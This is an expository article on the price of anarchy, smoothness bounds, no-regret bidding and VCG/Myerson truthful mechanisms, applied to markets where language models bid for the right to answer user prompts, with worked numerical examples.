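# The price of anarchy and dominant-strategy truthfulness when the agents are learned models

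## Values, reports and the efficiency of an outcome

In game theory, the price of anarchy measures how much a group loses when its members each pursue their own interests without central direction. It compares the outcome these agents settle into with the best outcome available to them. Mechanism design, a related field of economics, is the search for rules under which self-interested agents still produce a good result, often by making an honest report each agent's best choice. Both subjects developed around auctions, roads and computer networks, with people or firms as the agents. Researchers now apply them to markets in which the agents are trained models.

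A platform that receives a user's prompt may have to choose which of several language models should answer it. The models differ in skill and running cost, and each has a private estimate of how likely it is to answer well. The platform could keep records of what each model is good at, but measuring this and updating the records takes more work as the pool of models grows. It could instead ask the models to bid. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) analyses the bidding version, in which the winner pays the platform, answers the prompt and then collects a reward that depends on the quality of the answer. The reward might be a thumbs-up from the user, or money held in escrow until the winner's code passes a set of tests.

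An agent's value is what winning is worth to it before any payment. For a model serving a prompt, that is the expected reward minus the running cost. Suppose a good answer earns 1. Model A has a 95% chance of giving one and spends 0.05 on computation, so its value is 0.90. Model B has an 82% chance and spends 0.02, so its value is 0.80. A should get the prompt, but the platform does not observe either model's value.

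A mechanism is a rule that turns the agents' reports into an allocation (here, who gets the prompt) and payments. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, writes it as a function that picks the outcome and a payment function for each agent, all taking the full list of reports as input. An agent's profit is its value minus its payment, or zero if it loses and pays nothing. Papers also call this utility, payoff or surplus.

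Social welfare is the total value that an allocation creates. Payments drop out, because whatever the bidders pay, the platform receives:

(sum of values − sum of payments) + platform revenue = sum of values

With a single prompt, only the winner gets anything, so welfare is the winner's value, which is 0.90 if A serves the prompt and 0.80 if B does. An allocation is efficient if it achieves the highest possible welfare. Welfare doesn't include the user's gain because Trivedi and colleagues assume that users pay exactly what the answer is worth to them, and so gain nothing whoever wins. Trivedi and colleagues also leave out side benefits, such as those from an advertisement the winner puts in its answer. A market can therefore be efficient in this sense and still serve users badly if the reward is a poor measure of what they wanted.

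### Payments and the two auction rules

If the platform gave the prompt for free to whichever model reported the highest value, every model would gain by inflating its report. Roughgarden (2014), in *Lectures Notes on Algorithmic Game Theory*, describes such an auction as a game of "who can name the highest number". Payments discourage this by making exaggeration expensive.

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The winner can easily check the price, since it doesn't depend on what the platform reports about anyone else's bid. But if A bids its full value of 0.90 and wins, it makes no profit. A does better by shading, i.e. bidding below its value, and how far it should shade depends on rival bids it can't see.

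In a second-price auction, also called a Vickrey auction after the economist William Vickrey, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If both models bid honestly, A wins, pays 0.80 and keeps 0.10. A's own bid settles whether it wins but not what it pays, and for that reason honest bidding is a dominant strategy: a choice at least as good as any other, whatever the other agents do. A mechanism in which reporting one's true value is a dominant strategy is dominant-strategy truthful. (Papers write DSIC, for dominant-strategy incentive compatible.)

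Dominant strategies don't by themselves make a group better off. Roughgarden illustrates this with Braess's paradox. Drivers going from a suburb to a station have two routes, each with one wide road and one narrow road. A wide road takes an hour however many people use it, and a narrow road takes a number of hours equal to the fraction of drivers on it. The drivers split evenly and everyone arrives in 90 minutes. If a new, instant link then lets drivers use both narrow roads and skip both wide ones, that route is best for each driver no matter what the others do. Everyone takes it, the narrow roads fill up, and the trip takes two hours. A mechanism designer therefore needs both a dominant strategy and a rule that turns the resulting behaviour into a good outcome.

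### Equilibrium

When no dominant strategy exists, as in the first-price auction, analysts usually predict that agents will play a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. The basic version assumes that each agent knows the others' situations. Sealed bids and private values rule that out, so auction theory mostly uses the Bayes-Nash equilibrium. In this version, each agent knows its own value and the distribution of the others' values, a strategy is a function from value to bid, and no agent can raise its expected profit by bidding differently.

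Nisan works through the simplest case, a first-price auction with two bidders whose values are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the rival always bids half its value, a bid of x, up to one half, wins with probability 2x and earns an expected profit of 2x(v − x), where v is the bidder's own value. This profit is largest at x = v/2, so the best reply to a rival who bids half its value is to do the same. Both bidders bid well below their values, but no welfare is lost because they shade their bids by the same proportion, so the bidder with the higher value still wins.

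The outcome can be inefficient when the bidders' values come from different distributions. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2017) gives an equilibrium, due to Vickrey, for one bidder with values spread evenly from 0 to 1 and another with values spread evenly from 0 to 2. The stronger bidder usually faces a weak rival, so it bids further below its value. If A is the stronger bidder in the running case and B the weaker, A bids about 0.40 with a value of 0.90, and B bids about 0.46 with a value of 0.80. B gets the prompt, although A values it more.

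### The price of anarchy

Welfare in that outcome is 0.80 when 0.90 was available, so its efficiency is 0.80/0.90, or about 0.89. The price of anarchy applies the same kind of ratio to a whole market, averaging over all the values the agents might have:

price of anarchy = expected welfare at the worst equilibrium / expected optimal welfare

A ratio of 1 means the outcome is fully efficient. The formula divides one average by another, so prompts with more at stake count for more. To describe an auction format in general, Roughgarden and colleagues also take the worst case over every number of bidders and every distribution of values. This gives a lower bound that holds without knowledge of the particular market, though the ratio in a typical market may be well above it.

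Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced the ratio in *Worst-case equilibria* (1999) for agents sharing a network and called it the coordination ratio. The name "price of anarchy" came from a 2001 paper by Papadimitriou and soon replaced the old one.

The journal version of *Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009) uses costs in place of welfare, which is the source of a lasting confusion about the price of anarchy. Its agents send traffic over parallel links, and the cost to the system is the expected load on the busiest link. Suppose two agents have one unit of traffic each, and each picks one of two identical links by tossing a coin. Neither can gain by changing, since the other is equally likely to be on either link. Half the time they pick the same link, which then carries 2 units; otherwise each link carries 1. The expected load on the busiest link is 1.5, and a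 coordinator could have guaranteed 1, so the ratio is 3/2. The paper proves that the ratio for two identical links never exceeds 3/2, for any number of agents. For Braess's roads, the ratio is two hours over an hour and a half, or 4/3.

A cost ratio is 1 or more and a welfare ratio is 1 or less, and in both cases the loss grows with the distance from 1. Some auction papers put the optimum in the numerator of the welfare ratio, so a price of anarchy of 2 means that the outcome achieves half the optimal welfare. Inverting that figure recovers the welfare ratio, but inverting a cost ratio does not. Suppose A and B would each certainly earn the reward of 1, and A would spend 0.10 on the prompt while B would spend 0.20. Giving the prompt to B instead of A doubles the cost, a cost ratio of 2, but only reduces welfare from 0.90 to 0.80, a welfare ratio of about 0.89.

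The word "worst" in the definition matters because a game can have several equilibria of very different quality. In *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues give an example with k agents who need to connect the same two points. They can use a link that costs 1 or a link that costs k, and the users of each link split its cost equally. If everyone uses the expensive link, each pays 1, and an agent who moved alone to the cheap link would also pay 1. Nobody gains by moving, so the group can remain at this equilibrium and pay k times the necessary cost. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to use the cheap link, which is optimal.

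The price of stability is the same ratio computed for the best equilibrium. Anshelevich and colleagues argue that it suits systems in which a protocol proposes a solution and each agent only decides whether to defect from it, while the price of anarchy suits systems where nothing coordinates the agents. Even the best equilibrium can fall short of the optimum. For example, suppose four agents can share a path that costs slightly more than 1 or use private paths that cost 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Sharing minimizes the total cost, but the agent with the 1/4 path saves a little by leaving. This raises the others' shares, and they leave in turn, so the only equilibrium has all four on private paths at a total cost of about 2.08.

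Multiple equilibria also complicate the second-price auction. Suppose B bids 1 and A bids 0. B wins and pays nothing, and A could only win by paying 1 for something worth 0.90, so neither gains by changing its bid. The same bids would be an equilibrium if B's value were 0.01, so the worst-case ratio can come arbitrarily close to zero even though honesty is a dominant strategy. Theorists usually exclude such cases by assuming that nobody bids above its own value. That assumption seems fair for a bidder who understands the rules, since overbidding never helps in this auction and can lead to a loss, but it needs to be checked for a trained bidder.

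### Three sources of loss

Suppose the platform later finds that B served the prompt. Welfare was 0.80 and could have been 0.90, but the platform can't determine the cause from that shortfall alone.

An agent may have misstated its estimate. In the first-price example above, A estimated its value correctly but lost because it shaded its bid too far. A different payment rule can remove the reason to shade.

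The estimate itself may have been wrong. Suppose B puts its chance of success at 97% but succeeds on only 82% of such prompts. It then honestly reports a value of 0.95, beats A in a second-price auction, and pays 0.90 for a prompt worth 0.80 to it. B's estimates are not calibrated, since calibration requires that events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. A truthful mechanism gives an agent a reason to report its estimate, but doesn't correct errors in that estimate.

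A mechanism may also choose badly even when every agent is honest and well informed. Trivedi and colleagues tested two rules that take no bids on EmbedLLM, a dataset of scored answers from 112 language models to more than 30,000 prompts. Sending every prompt to the model with the highest average value captured 78.1% of the achievable welfare. Grouping similar prompts into 20 clusters and sending each cluster to its own best model captured 89.4%. On the worst cluster for each rule, the figures were 6% and 64% respectively. Both rules ignore what a model could report about the individual prompt. Sometimes a designer has little choice but to discard information. With 20 different items for sale, a full report would need a value for every possible bundle, over a million numbers per bidder, so sellers commonly take a separate bid on each item.

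The price of anarchy reflects misreporting and bad rules, since both can lower welfare at equilibrium. It does not reflect mistaken estimates whenever the analyst computes both terms of the ratio from the agents' own figures. The EmbedLLM simulation does this, using one estimate of each model's accuracy as both the bidder's value and the measure of welfare. Under this method, a market of very overconfident models could have a price of anarchy of 1, the best possible value, while sending most prompts to the wrong model.

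### What the classical theory assumes about agents

The classical results rest on a particular picture of an agent, and three parts of it matter most for trained models.

In the standard model of private values, each agent has a fixed value that doesn't change with the wording of the auction, the history of past rounds or other agents' information. Nisan warns that most of the basic results fail once values are interdependent, meaning that one agent's information affects what the outcome is worth to another. The standard model also leaves out hidden actions, such as a learned model winning the auction and then putting less work into its answer than its bid was based on.

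The standard model assumes that the agent knows this value. Trivedi and colleagues note that in a market for prompts, nobody knows the reward or the cost until the response exists. They recover the standard model by using the expected reward minus the expected cost as the value, which works if the agent can compute that expectation correctly. Bayes-Nash equilibrium also requires the agent to know how its rivals' values are distributed. Roughgarden and colleagues describe bidders in this model as arriving with their beliefs about the competition formed and the equilibrium worked out. They call that a strong assumption for repeated auctions with small stakes. A market that sells one prompt at a time holds auctions of this kind.

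The agent's only goal is profit, which is its value minus its payment. In the Bayesian results, the agent is also risk-neutral, so it values a 50% chance of 2 as much as a certain 1. Profit is a reasonable first guess at the goal of a firm bidding on a contract, but a language model's goal depends on what its training rewarded, which may have had nothing to do with auctions.

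## How the welfare loss of an auction is bounded

In Vickrey's example from the previous section, with values from 0 to 1 for the weaker bidder and from 0 to 2 for the stronger, a first-price auction gave the prompt to the wrong model. Roughgarden and colleagues give the equilibrium bids behind that result, for a bidder with value v:

weaker bidder's bid = 4/(3v) × (1 − √(1 − 3v²/4))

stronger bidder's bid = 4/(3v) × (√(1 + 3v²/4) − 1)

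With these, B, whose value is 0.80, bids about 0.465 and wins, while A, whose value is 0.90, bids about 0.397 and loses.

Neither model could gain by bidding differently. The stronger bidder bids less than b when its value is below 8b/(4 − 3b²), which happens with probability 4b/(4 − 3b²). If the weaker bidder has value v and bids b, its expected profit is therefore (v − b) × 4b/(4 − 3b²). This is largest when v = 8b/(4 + 3b²), which is the first formula solved for v. A similar calculation for the stronger bidder gives the second formula.

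Under these formulas, when A's value is 0.90, B wins with any value above 0.71. Across all possible pairs of values, the bidder with the lower value wins one auction in twelve, and the average welfare loss in those auctions is about 0.25. Optimal welfare averages 1.08, so the equilibrium achieves about 98% of it.

The loss disappears whenever all the values come from the same distribution, because every bidder then uses the same increasing bid function, so the one with the highest value wins. With n bidders whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, each bids (n − 1)/n of its value, which is half with two bidders and 90% with ten. The models in a prompt market are unlikely to have values that all come from the same distribution.

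Explicit formulas like Vickrey's are rare, and small changes to the values can transform the equilibrium. *First Price Auction is 1-1/e^2 Efficient* (Jin and Lu, 2022) gives an example with two bidders, Alice and Bob. Bob's value is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If Alice's value is always 2, there is an efficient equilibrium in which she always bids 1 and wins. If her value is always 1, there are infinitely many equilibria, all inefficient and all with random bids. In the simplest one, Alice draws a random bid between 1/2 and 3/4, and Bob wins 55% of the time when his value is 3/4.

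### A bound that doesn't require solving for the equilibrium

Roughgarden and colleagues show that a first-price auction achieves at least half the optimal welfare at equilibrium, whatever the number of bidders and the distribution of their values. They prove this by considering what each agent would earn if it alone switched to bidding half its value. Here v is an agent's value and p is the highest bid before the switch, which is the price the winner pays.

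1. If the agent wins with its new bid, it earns v/2. If it loses, it earns nothing, but some rival must have bid at least v/2, so v/2 − p is zero or negative. In either case, the profit from switching is at least v/2 − p.

2. The profit from switching is also never negative, because the agent bids below its value. Use the first inequality for the agent with the highest value and zero for everyone else. Adding up over the agents gives:

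   sum of profits from switching ≥ ½ × optimal welfare − p

3. At equilibrium, no agent can raise its expected profit by switching. The agents' actual profits are therefore at least as large on average:

   expected total profit ≥ ½ × expected optimal welfare − expected price

4. Welfare is the agents' total profit plus the price. Adding the expected price to both sides gives:

   expected welfare ≥ ½ × expected optimal welfare

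For example, if A switched to bidding half its value, 0.45, it would lose to B's bid of 0.465. The switch is unprofitable only because the price is already above half of A's value, and B wouldn't pay that price unless the prompt was worth at least that much to B. If B had bid much less, A could have won by bidding 0.45, and A's equilibrium strategy would have to do at least as well on average.

The proof uses the equilibrium assumption only in step 3, to rule out that an agent could gain by switching to a bid of half its value. It doesn't use the bid functions or the distribution of values, and it doesn't assume that the agents' values are independent. If the agents make small mistakes, so that each of the n agents could gain up to ε from that switch, expected welfare is still at most nε below half the optimum.

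A better deviation gives a better bound. Bidding half its value would earn A 0.45 against a rival bid of 0.44 and nothing against a rival bid of 0.46. Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012), in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, instead use a random bid x between 0 and (1 − 1/e)v, where e ≈ 2.718, with probability density 1/(v − x). As x rises, the density grows at the same rate as the profit from winning, v − x, shrinks, so the two cancel. If the highest rival bid is p, the expected profit is:

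∫ (v − x) × 1/(v − x) dx, from p to (1 − 1/e)v, which equals (1 − 1/e)v − p

This would earn A about 0.10 on average against B's bid of 0.465. Replacing v/2 − p with the new expression and keeping the other steps the same raises the bound from 1/2 to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

This argument can't prove a bound above 63%, whichever deviation it uses. *Robust Analysis of First-Price Auctions with Large Supply* (Hartline, Shah and von Allmen, 2026) describes the argument as a tradeoff in which an agent at equilibrium either makes a large profit or faces strong competition. For an agent with value v, the worst case is when the highest rival bid is below x with probability v/(e(v − x)). Any bid up to (1 − 1/e)v then earns the agent v/e on average, about 0.37v, and the highest rival bid averages (1 − 2/e)v, about 0.26v, for a total of 63% of v. Proving a better bound requires showing that such rival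 bids can't arise at equilibrium.

### Smoothness

The same four steps work for many other mechanisms. Syrgkanis and Tardos call a mechanism (λ, μ)-smooth if each agent has a deviation, possibly a random one, such that whatever the agents are currently doing:

sum of expected profits from deviating ≥ λ × optimal welfare − μ × revenue

Each agent deviates alone while the others keep their bids. The inequality must hold for every set of values and every set of bids, including bids that no sensible agent would make. The first-price auction is (1/2, 1)-smooth when the deviations are half-value bids, and (1 − 1/e, 1)-smooth when they are the random bids.

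A (λ, μ)-smooth mechanism achieves at least λ/max(1, μ) of the optimal welfare at equilibrium. Welfare is total profit plus revenue, and no agent gains by deviating, so welfare is at least λ × optimal welfare + (1 − μ) × revenue. If μ is 1 or less, the revenue term is nonnegative and the guarantee is λ. If μ is larger, the revenue term is negative, but revenue is at most welfare because agents who are free to stay out never pay more in total than they receive in value. Substituting welfare for revenue and rearranging gives λ/μ.

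The parameters λ and μ measure how far a mechanism is from having market-clearing prices. If every agent could always get its part of the best allocation by paying the current price for it, the mechanism would be (1, 1)-smooth and its equilibria would be fully efficient. A lower λ means that an agent can secure only some of the value of its part by deviating, and a higher μ means that it may have to pay more than the current price.

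A second example is the all-pay auction, in which losers also pay their bids. It resembles a contest where every model does the work and the platform rewards only the best answer. Suppose the agent with the highest value, v, bids an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and v. If the highest rival bid is p, the agent wins with probability (v − p)/v, so its expected value from winning is v − p, and it pays v/2 on average. Its expected profit is therefore at least v/2 − p. The other agents can bid zero, so the auction is (1/2, 1)-smooth and achieves at least half the optimal welfare. This proof works even though all-pay auctions have no equilibrium in which every agent bids a definite amount.

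The bound for second-price auctions requires a modified definition and the assumption that no agent bids above its own value, because of the bad equilibria described in the previous section.

### Random bids and private values

In a smooth mechanism, an agent's deviation can't depend on its rivals' current bids. Dropping this restriction would give a bound too strong to hold in general. Suppose several prompts are for sale in separate first-price auctions, each model can serve only one, and all values and bids are known. Each model could then bid slightly more than the current price of the prompt it would get in the optimal allocation. If no model gains by doing so, the allocation must already be optimal.

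When bids are random, so is the price a model has to beat, and the equilibrium can be inefficient. Roughgarden and colleagues give an example that applies to two models and two prompts. Each model has a value of 1 for either prompt and can bid on only one. At one equilibrium, each model picks a prompt at random and bids x or less with probability x/(1 − x), for x between 0 and 1/2. Half the time they pick the same prompt and the other goes unserved, so expected welfare is 1.5 out of a possible 2. With n models and n prompts, the expected share of the maximum welfare falls towards 1 − 1/e as n grows.

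Smoothness handles random bids because a deviation that works against every possible set of rival bids also works on average. Results that extend a bound from a simple setting to a more complicated one in this way are called extension theorems. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) developed the approach for games in general, because a bound that holds only at a Nash equilibrium is of little use if the participants never reach one.

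When there are several prompts and values are private, the prompt a model should bid on in the deviation, which is the one it would get in the best allocation, depends on values it can't see. The model can instead draw imaginary values for its rivals from the known distribution, work out the best allocation for those values, and bid on the prompt it would receive there. If the agents' values are independent, the imaginary rivals are statistically identical to the real ones, and the same guarantee holds for Bayes-Nash equilibria. The guarantee only requires that a model could bid this way, so no platform or model has to carry out the procedure.

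This trick fails when values are correlated, because a model's own value then gives information about how its rivals are bidding. *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information* (Roughgarden, 2014) notes that smooth games have no general extension theorem for this case. In some smooth auctions with correlated values, the share of welfare achieved shrinks towards zero as the number of agents and items grows. A first-price auction for a single prompt avoids this problem because an agent can compute half its value, or draw the random bid, without knowing anyone else's value. The 63% guarantee therefore holds for one prompt even if its difficulty affects every model's value.

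### Agents that learn instead of calculating

A model that bids on thousands of prompts may adjust its bids by trial and error and never settle into an equilibrium. A common assumption about such bidders is that they have no regret. After T rounds, an agent's average regret for a fixed action is:

(1/T) × (total payoff from always taking that action − total payoff received)

The calculation holds the other agents' actions in each round unchanged. A no-regret learner is an algorithm for which this quantity approaches zero or becomes negative for every fixed action as T grows, so its average payoff becomes at least as good as that of the best fixed action in hindsight. Several simple algorithms have this property, including multiplicative weights, which chooses an action more often the better it would have done in past rounds.

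The smoothness guarantee extends to these learners with little change to the proof. If an agent's value stays the same, its no-regret property means that it does about as well on average as it would have by always bidding half that value. This replaces the equilibrium condition in step 3, and averaging over rounds gives the same bound for long-run welfare. Roughgarden and colleagues report that the guarantee also holds if each agent draws a new value every round, as a model facing a stream of different prompts would.

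The group of bidders may also change over time. In *Learning and Efficiency in Games with Dynamic Population*, Lykouris, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) study games where, after every round, each agent has a small probability of being replaced by an arbitrary newcomer. Ordinary no-regret learning is too weak for this setting, since a bid that is best on average over a year may be poor in any given week. They assume instead that agents have low regret over every sufficiently long stretch of rounds. For separate auctions in which each agent wants one item, agents then achieve close to a quarter of the optimal welfare (the paper uses the inverse ratio, 4). The turnover rate this result allows doesn't depend on the number of agents or items.

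No-regret learning can produce worse outcomes than Nash equilibrium. *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions* (Feldman, Lucier and Nisan, 2016) studies a first-price auction for one item in which everyone knows all the values. Every Nash equilibrium of this auction is fully efficient, but no-regret bidding guarantees only 63% of the optimal welfare, or 81% if bidders never bid above their values, and some examples reach these bounds.

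In one of the paper's examples, Alice values the item at 1 and Bob values it at 2. In 96% of rounds, Bob wins with a bid between 0.5 and 1, and Alice bids just below him. In the other 4%, both bid 0.1 or less and Alice wins. Bob earns 1.016 per round on average. His best fixed bid is 1, which would win every round and earn 1 per round, so he has no regret. He would earn more by raising his bid only in the rounds when both bid low, but the no-regret condition compares his earnings only with those from fixed bids. Welfare would be highest if Bob always won, and Alice's wins reduce it by about 2%.

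### Many auctions at once

Platforms rarely sell a single prompt on its own. Suppose that A would get a value of 0.90 from serving either of two prompts but has capacity for only one, and that the platform sells both at the same time in separate second-price auctions. If A bids 0.90 in each, it may win both and pay for a prompt it can't serve. The pair of auctions is therefore not truthful, even though each auction is truthful by itself. For this reason, Syrgkanis and Tardos look for a property that still holds when auctions run simultaneously.

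A composition theorem shows that if each auction is (λ, μ)-smooth and the agents' values are complement-free, the whole collection of auctions is also (λ, μ)-smooth. Complement-free roughly means that no item becomes more useful because the agent also has another. Formally, an agent has several price lists, each giving every item a fixed worth, and its value for a set of items is the highest total that any list assigns to the set. A model with capacity for one prompt fits this definition because it has one list per prompt, with that prompt at its full value and the others at zero. Any value function with diminishing returns also fits.

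The proof starts with the best overall allocation and replaces each agent's true values with the list that gives its value for the items it would receive in that allocation. Each auction then has its own smoothness inequality, and these add up to one inequality for the whole collection. The replacement is valid because an agent's true value for a set is the highest value that any of its lists gives, so a single list never overstates what the agent gets by deviating.

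Simultaneous first-price auctions therefore achieve at least 63% of the optimal welfare when agents have independent, complement-free values. This guarantee is no worse than the one smoothness gives for a single item, even though the bidding problem is far too complicated to solve directly. Sequential auctions are harder to analyse because changing a bid in one round can affect prices in every later round. If each agent wants only one item, Syrgkanis and Tardos show that the guarantee becomes λ/(μ + 1), which is about 32% for first-price auctions.

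### The exact worst case for one item

For correlated values, the worst-case welfare of a single first-price auction is 63% of the optimum. For independent values, the worst case was unknown for years. Researchers had proved that welfare is always at least 74.3% of the optimum and had found an example where it is 86.9%. Jin and Lu then proved that the worst case is exactly 1 − 1/e², or about 86.5%.

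They had to abandon smoothness to do it. Their proof starts from the agents' bids and works back to their values. Let Bₖ(b) be the probability that rival k bids at most b, and Bₖ′(b) its rate of change. An agent that bids b at equilibrium must then have the value:

b + 1 / (sum over rivals k of Bₖ′(b)/Bₖ(b))

In the symmetric two-bidder example from the previous section, bids are spread evenly up to 1/2, so B(b) = 2b and the formula gives a value of 2b, which matches each bidder bidding half its value. Because the bids alone determine both the values and the strategies, Jin and Lu can search over sets of bid distributions without solving for any equilibrium. They then alter an arbitrary market step by step, never improving its efficiency, until only one kind of market is left.

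That market has one agent whose value is always 1 and a large crowd of weak agents. The highest value in the crowd varies but never exceeds about 0.73. Each weak agent has almost no chance of winning, but the strong agent still has to guess the crowd's highest bid. It sometimes guesses too low, and a weak agent wins.

*The Price of Stability for First Price Auction* (2022) shows that the worst-case bounds are the same for the best equilibrium as for the worst, at 63% of optimal welfare with correlated values and 86.5% with independent values. Independence is doubtful for models bidding on the same prompt, because a hard prompt lowers every model's chance of success. Trivedi and colleagues ask how close to the 86.5% bound welfare stays when values are only approximately independent.

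Hartline and colleagues show that the welfare loss of a first-price auction for k identical units vanishes as k grows. Their result assumes that values are independent, that each agent wants one unit, and that every agent has at least some minimum chance of having a value in any given part of the range. To win, an agent only needs to beat the k-th highest rival bid, which becomes predictable when there are many units. Agents then expect almost the same threshold and have little room to misjudge it. If agents only come within ε of their best possible profit, some loss can remain however many units there are, but it is at most of order ε × log(1/ε).

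### Items that are worth more together

None of these guarantees covers separate auctions for items that complement each other. Suppose a platform splits a job into two subtasks and auctions them separately. Model A values the pair at 1 but has no use for one alone, because its approach works only if it controls both. Model B values either one at 0.60 and has no use for a second. Welfare is highest when A gets both. But if A pays a total of 1 or less for them, at least one sold for 0.50 or less, and B would gain by outbidding A for it. So there is no equilibrium in which A reliably wins both.

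At one equilibrium, B picks a subtask at random and bids up to 0.50 on it, while A bids the same random amount on each subtask. A wins both only about 56% of the time. In most of the other cases, A pays for a subtask it can't use, which auction theorists call the exposure problem. Expected welfare is about 0.83 out of a possible 1.

Roughgarden and colleagues cite a proof that two bidders in simultaneous first-price auctions can get an arbitrarily small share of the optimal welfare as the number of items grows. No other auction solves this problem unless the number of bids per agent grows exponentially with the number of items.

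The argument for this comes from the study of communication. When items can complement each other in arbitrary ways, agents who want to find even a roughly optimal allocation must exchange an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of items, however honest and cooperative they are. If a simple auction had good equilibria, the agents could find a good allocation by working out an equilibrium of that auction, and this would take far less communication. Since no such shortcut exists, neither does the auction. (The proof technically covers approximate equilibria, in which each agent is within some tiny amount of its best profit.)

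These are worst cases, and large markets can avoid them under certain conditions. Feldman, Immorlica and colleagues (2015), in *The Price of Anarchy in Large Games*, consider a market with a fixed number of types of goods, where the supply of each type grows with the number of agents. The seller charges one price per unit for each type, and agents want at most a fixed number of units of each. Even when goods are complements, welfare approaches the optimum as the number of agents n grows, with a shortfall proportional to 1/√n.

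This result assumes that each agent has some small chance of not turning up. Without that uncertainty, welfare can be lost even in a large market. In one of the paper's examples, k agents compete for k identical units, and each agent values a first unit at between 2 and 3 and a second unit at somewhat less. At one equilibrium, everyone bids for a single unit and the price is zero. Winning a second unit would raise the price of both to at least 2, so the agent would pay at least 4 more for a unit worth at most 3. Average welfare per unit therefore stays at about 2.67, when 2.75 is possible, however large the market gets.

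## When truthful reporting is dominant and efficient

The guarantees in the previous section bound the welfare lost when agents misreport their values. Mechanism designers also try to remove the reason to misreport. The second-price auction does this for a single item, because no bid earns an agent more than bidding its true value would.

To prove this, let v be the agent's value and p the highest rival bid. The agent earns v − p if it wins and nothing if it loses. The table compares an honest bid of v with another bid b. It omits ties, which don't change the conclusion.

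| Other bid b | Highest rival bid p | Honest bid earns | Bid b earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| above v | below v | v − p | v − p |
| above v | between v and b | 0 | v − p, a loss |
| above v | above b | 0 | 0 |
| below v | below b | v − p | v − p |
| below v | between b and v | v − p, a profit | 0 |
| below v | above v | 0 | 0 |

The honest bid does better in two rows and equally well in the other four. Game theorists call such a strategy weakly dominant. If model A values the prompt at 0.90 but bids 1.00, the outcome changes only when B bids between 0.90 and 1.00. A then pays more than the prompt is worth to it.

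The proof compares the two bids separately for every possible p. An agent therefore needs no beliefs about its rivals, even if they bid irrationally, and it doesn't have to be risk-neutral. If all agents bid honestly, the one with the highest value wins, so the auction is efficient.

### The VCG mechanism

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends this idea to any number of items. Suppose a platform has a coding task and a translation task, and three models that can each take on one task. Their values are:

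| Model | Coding | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.50 |

1. Each model reports its value for each task. Assume for now that all the reports are honest.

2. The platform chooses the allocation with the highest reported welfare. Here B gets the coding task and A the translation task, for a total of 1.60. A values the coding task more than B does, but giving it to A would leave a worse model for the translation and a total of at most 1.40.

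3. The platform charges each model the loss it causes the others. This is the highest welfare the others could reach without that model, minus what they get in the chosen allocation.

| Model | Others' best without it | Others' welfare now | Payment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| B | 1.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| C | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0 | 0 |

A would rather have the coding task if the price were the same, so it might report that the translation is worth nothing to it. The best reported allocation then gives A the coding task and C the translation. Without A, the others could still get a total of 1.30, but now they get only C's 0.50, so A pays 0.80. Its profit drops from 0.30 to 0.10.

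C also loses by exaggerating. If it reports 0.75 for the translation, it wins that task and pays 0.70 for something worth 0.50 to it. In both cases the misreporting agent's profit falls by 0.20, and welfare falls by the same amount, from 1.60 to 1.40.

With one task, VCG is the second-price auction. VCG also solves the exposure problem from the previous section, where A valued a pair of subtasks at 1 and B valued either one at 0.60. A reports a value for the pair, wins both subtasks and pays 0.60. Welfare is 1, compared with about 0.83 in the separate first-price auctions. But agents may have to report a value for every bundle, and the platform has to find the best of a very large number of allocations.

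### Why lying doesn't pay

VCG belongs to a family of mechanisms that the economist Theodore Groves described in 1973. Nisan and Ronen (2011), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, write the payment to agent i as:

payment to i = sum of the others' reported values for the chosen outcome + hᵢ

Here hᵢ can be any function of the others' reports, but it can't depend on agent i's own report. Adding the agent's true value for the outcome gives its profit:

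profit of i = (i's true value + the others' reported values) + hᵢ

The expression in brackets is total welfare, calculated from agent i's true value and the others' reports. The agent can't affect hᵢ, so its payoff is highest at the outcome that maximizes this total. If it reports truthfully, the platform chooses that outcome, so misreporting can't make the agent better off. This holds whether or not the others report truthfully, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy.

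If hᵢ were zero, the platform would pay each model the value that the others receive. In the example it would pay 0.80 to A, 0.80 to B and 1.60 to C, which together is twice the welfare that the tasks create. VCG sets hᵢ to minus the highest welfare the others could reach without agent i, which turns these payouts into charges. Each agent's profit is then the amount it adds to total welfare. For A this is 1.60 − 1.30 = 0.30.

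In general, no other payments would work. Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, build on their earlier proof that every efficient, dominant-strategy truthful mechanism is a Groves mechanism. That proof allowed agents to have any values. Holmstrom (1979) extended it to restricted sets of values, including every convex set. A designer who wants both properties can therefore choose only hᵢ, and can't avoid any weakness that all Groves payments share.

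### Agents with one private number

A designer who can accept some inefficiency has more freedom. When each agent's private information is a single number, such as its value for one prompt, Roger Myerson's 1981 lemma describes every truthful mechanism. Payments that make honesty dominant exist if and only if each agent's probability of winning, x(b), never falls as its report b rises while the other reports stay fixed.

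To see why this monotonicity is necessary, take two possible values, a high one v and a low one w, and let t(b) be the payment for a report of b. An agent with value v must not gain by reporting w, and an agent with value w must not gain by reporting v:

v·x(v) − t(v) ≥ v·x(w) − t(w)

w·x(w) − t(w) ≥ w·x(v) − t(v)

Adding the two lines cancels the payments and leaves (v − w)(x(v) − x(w)) ≥ 0, so the higher value must win at least as often. The lemma also gives the payments. If an agent that reports zero pays nothing, they must be:

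t(b) = b·x(b) − ∫ x(z) dz, from 0 to b

In a second-price auction, x jumps from 0 to 1 at the highest rival bid p. A winner who bids b therefore pays b − (b − p), which is p.

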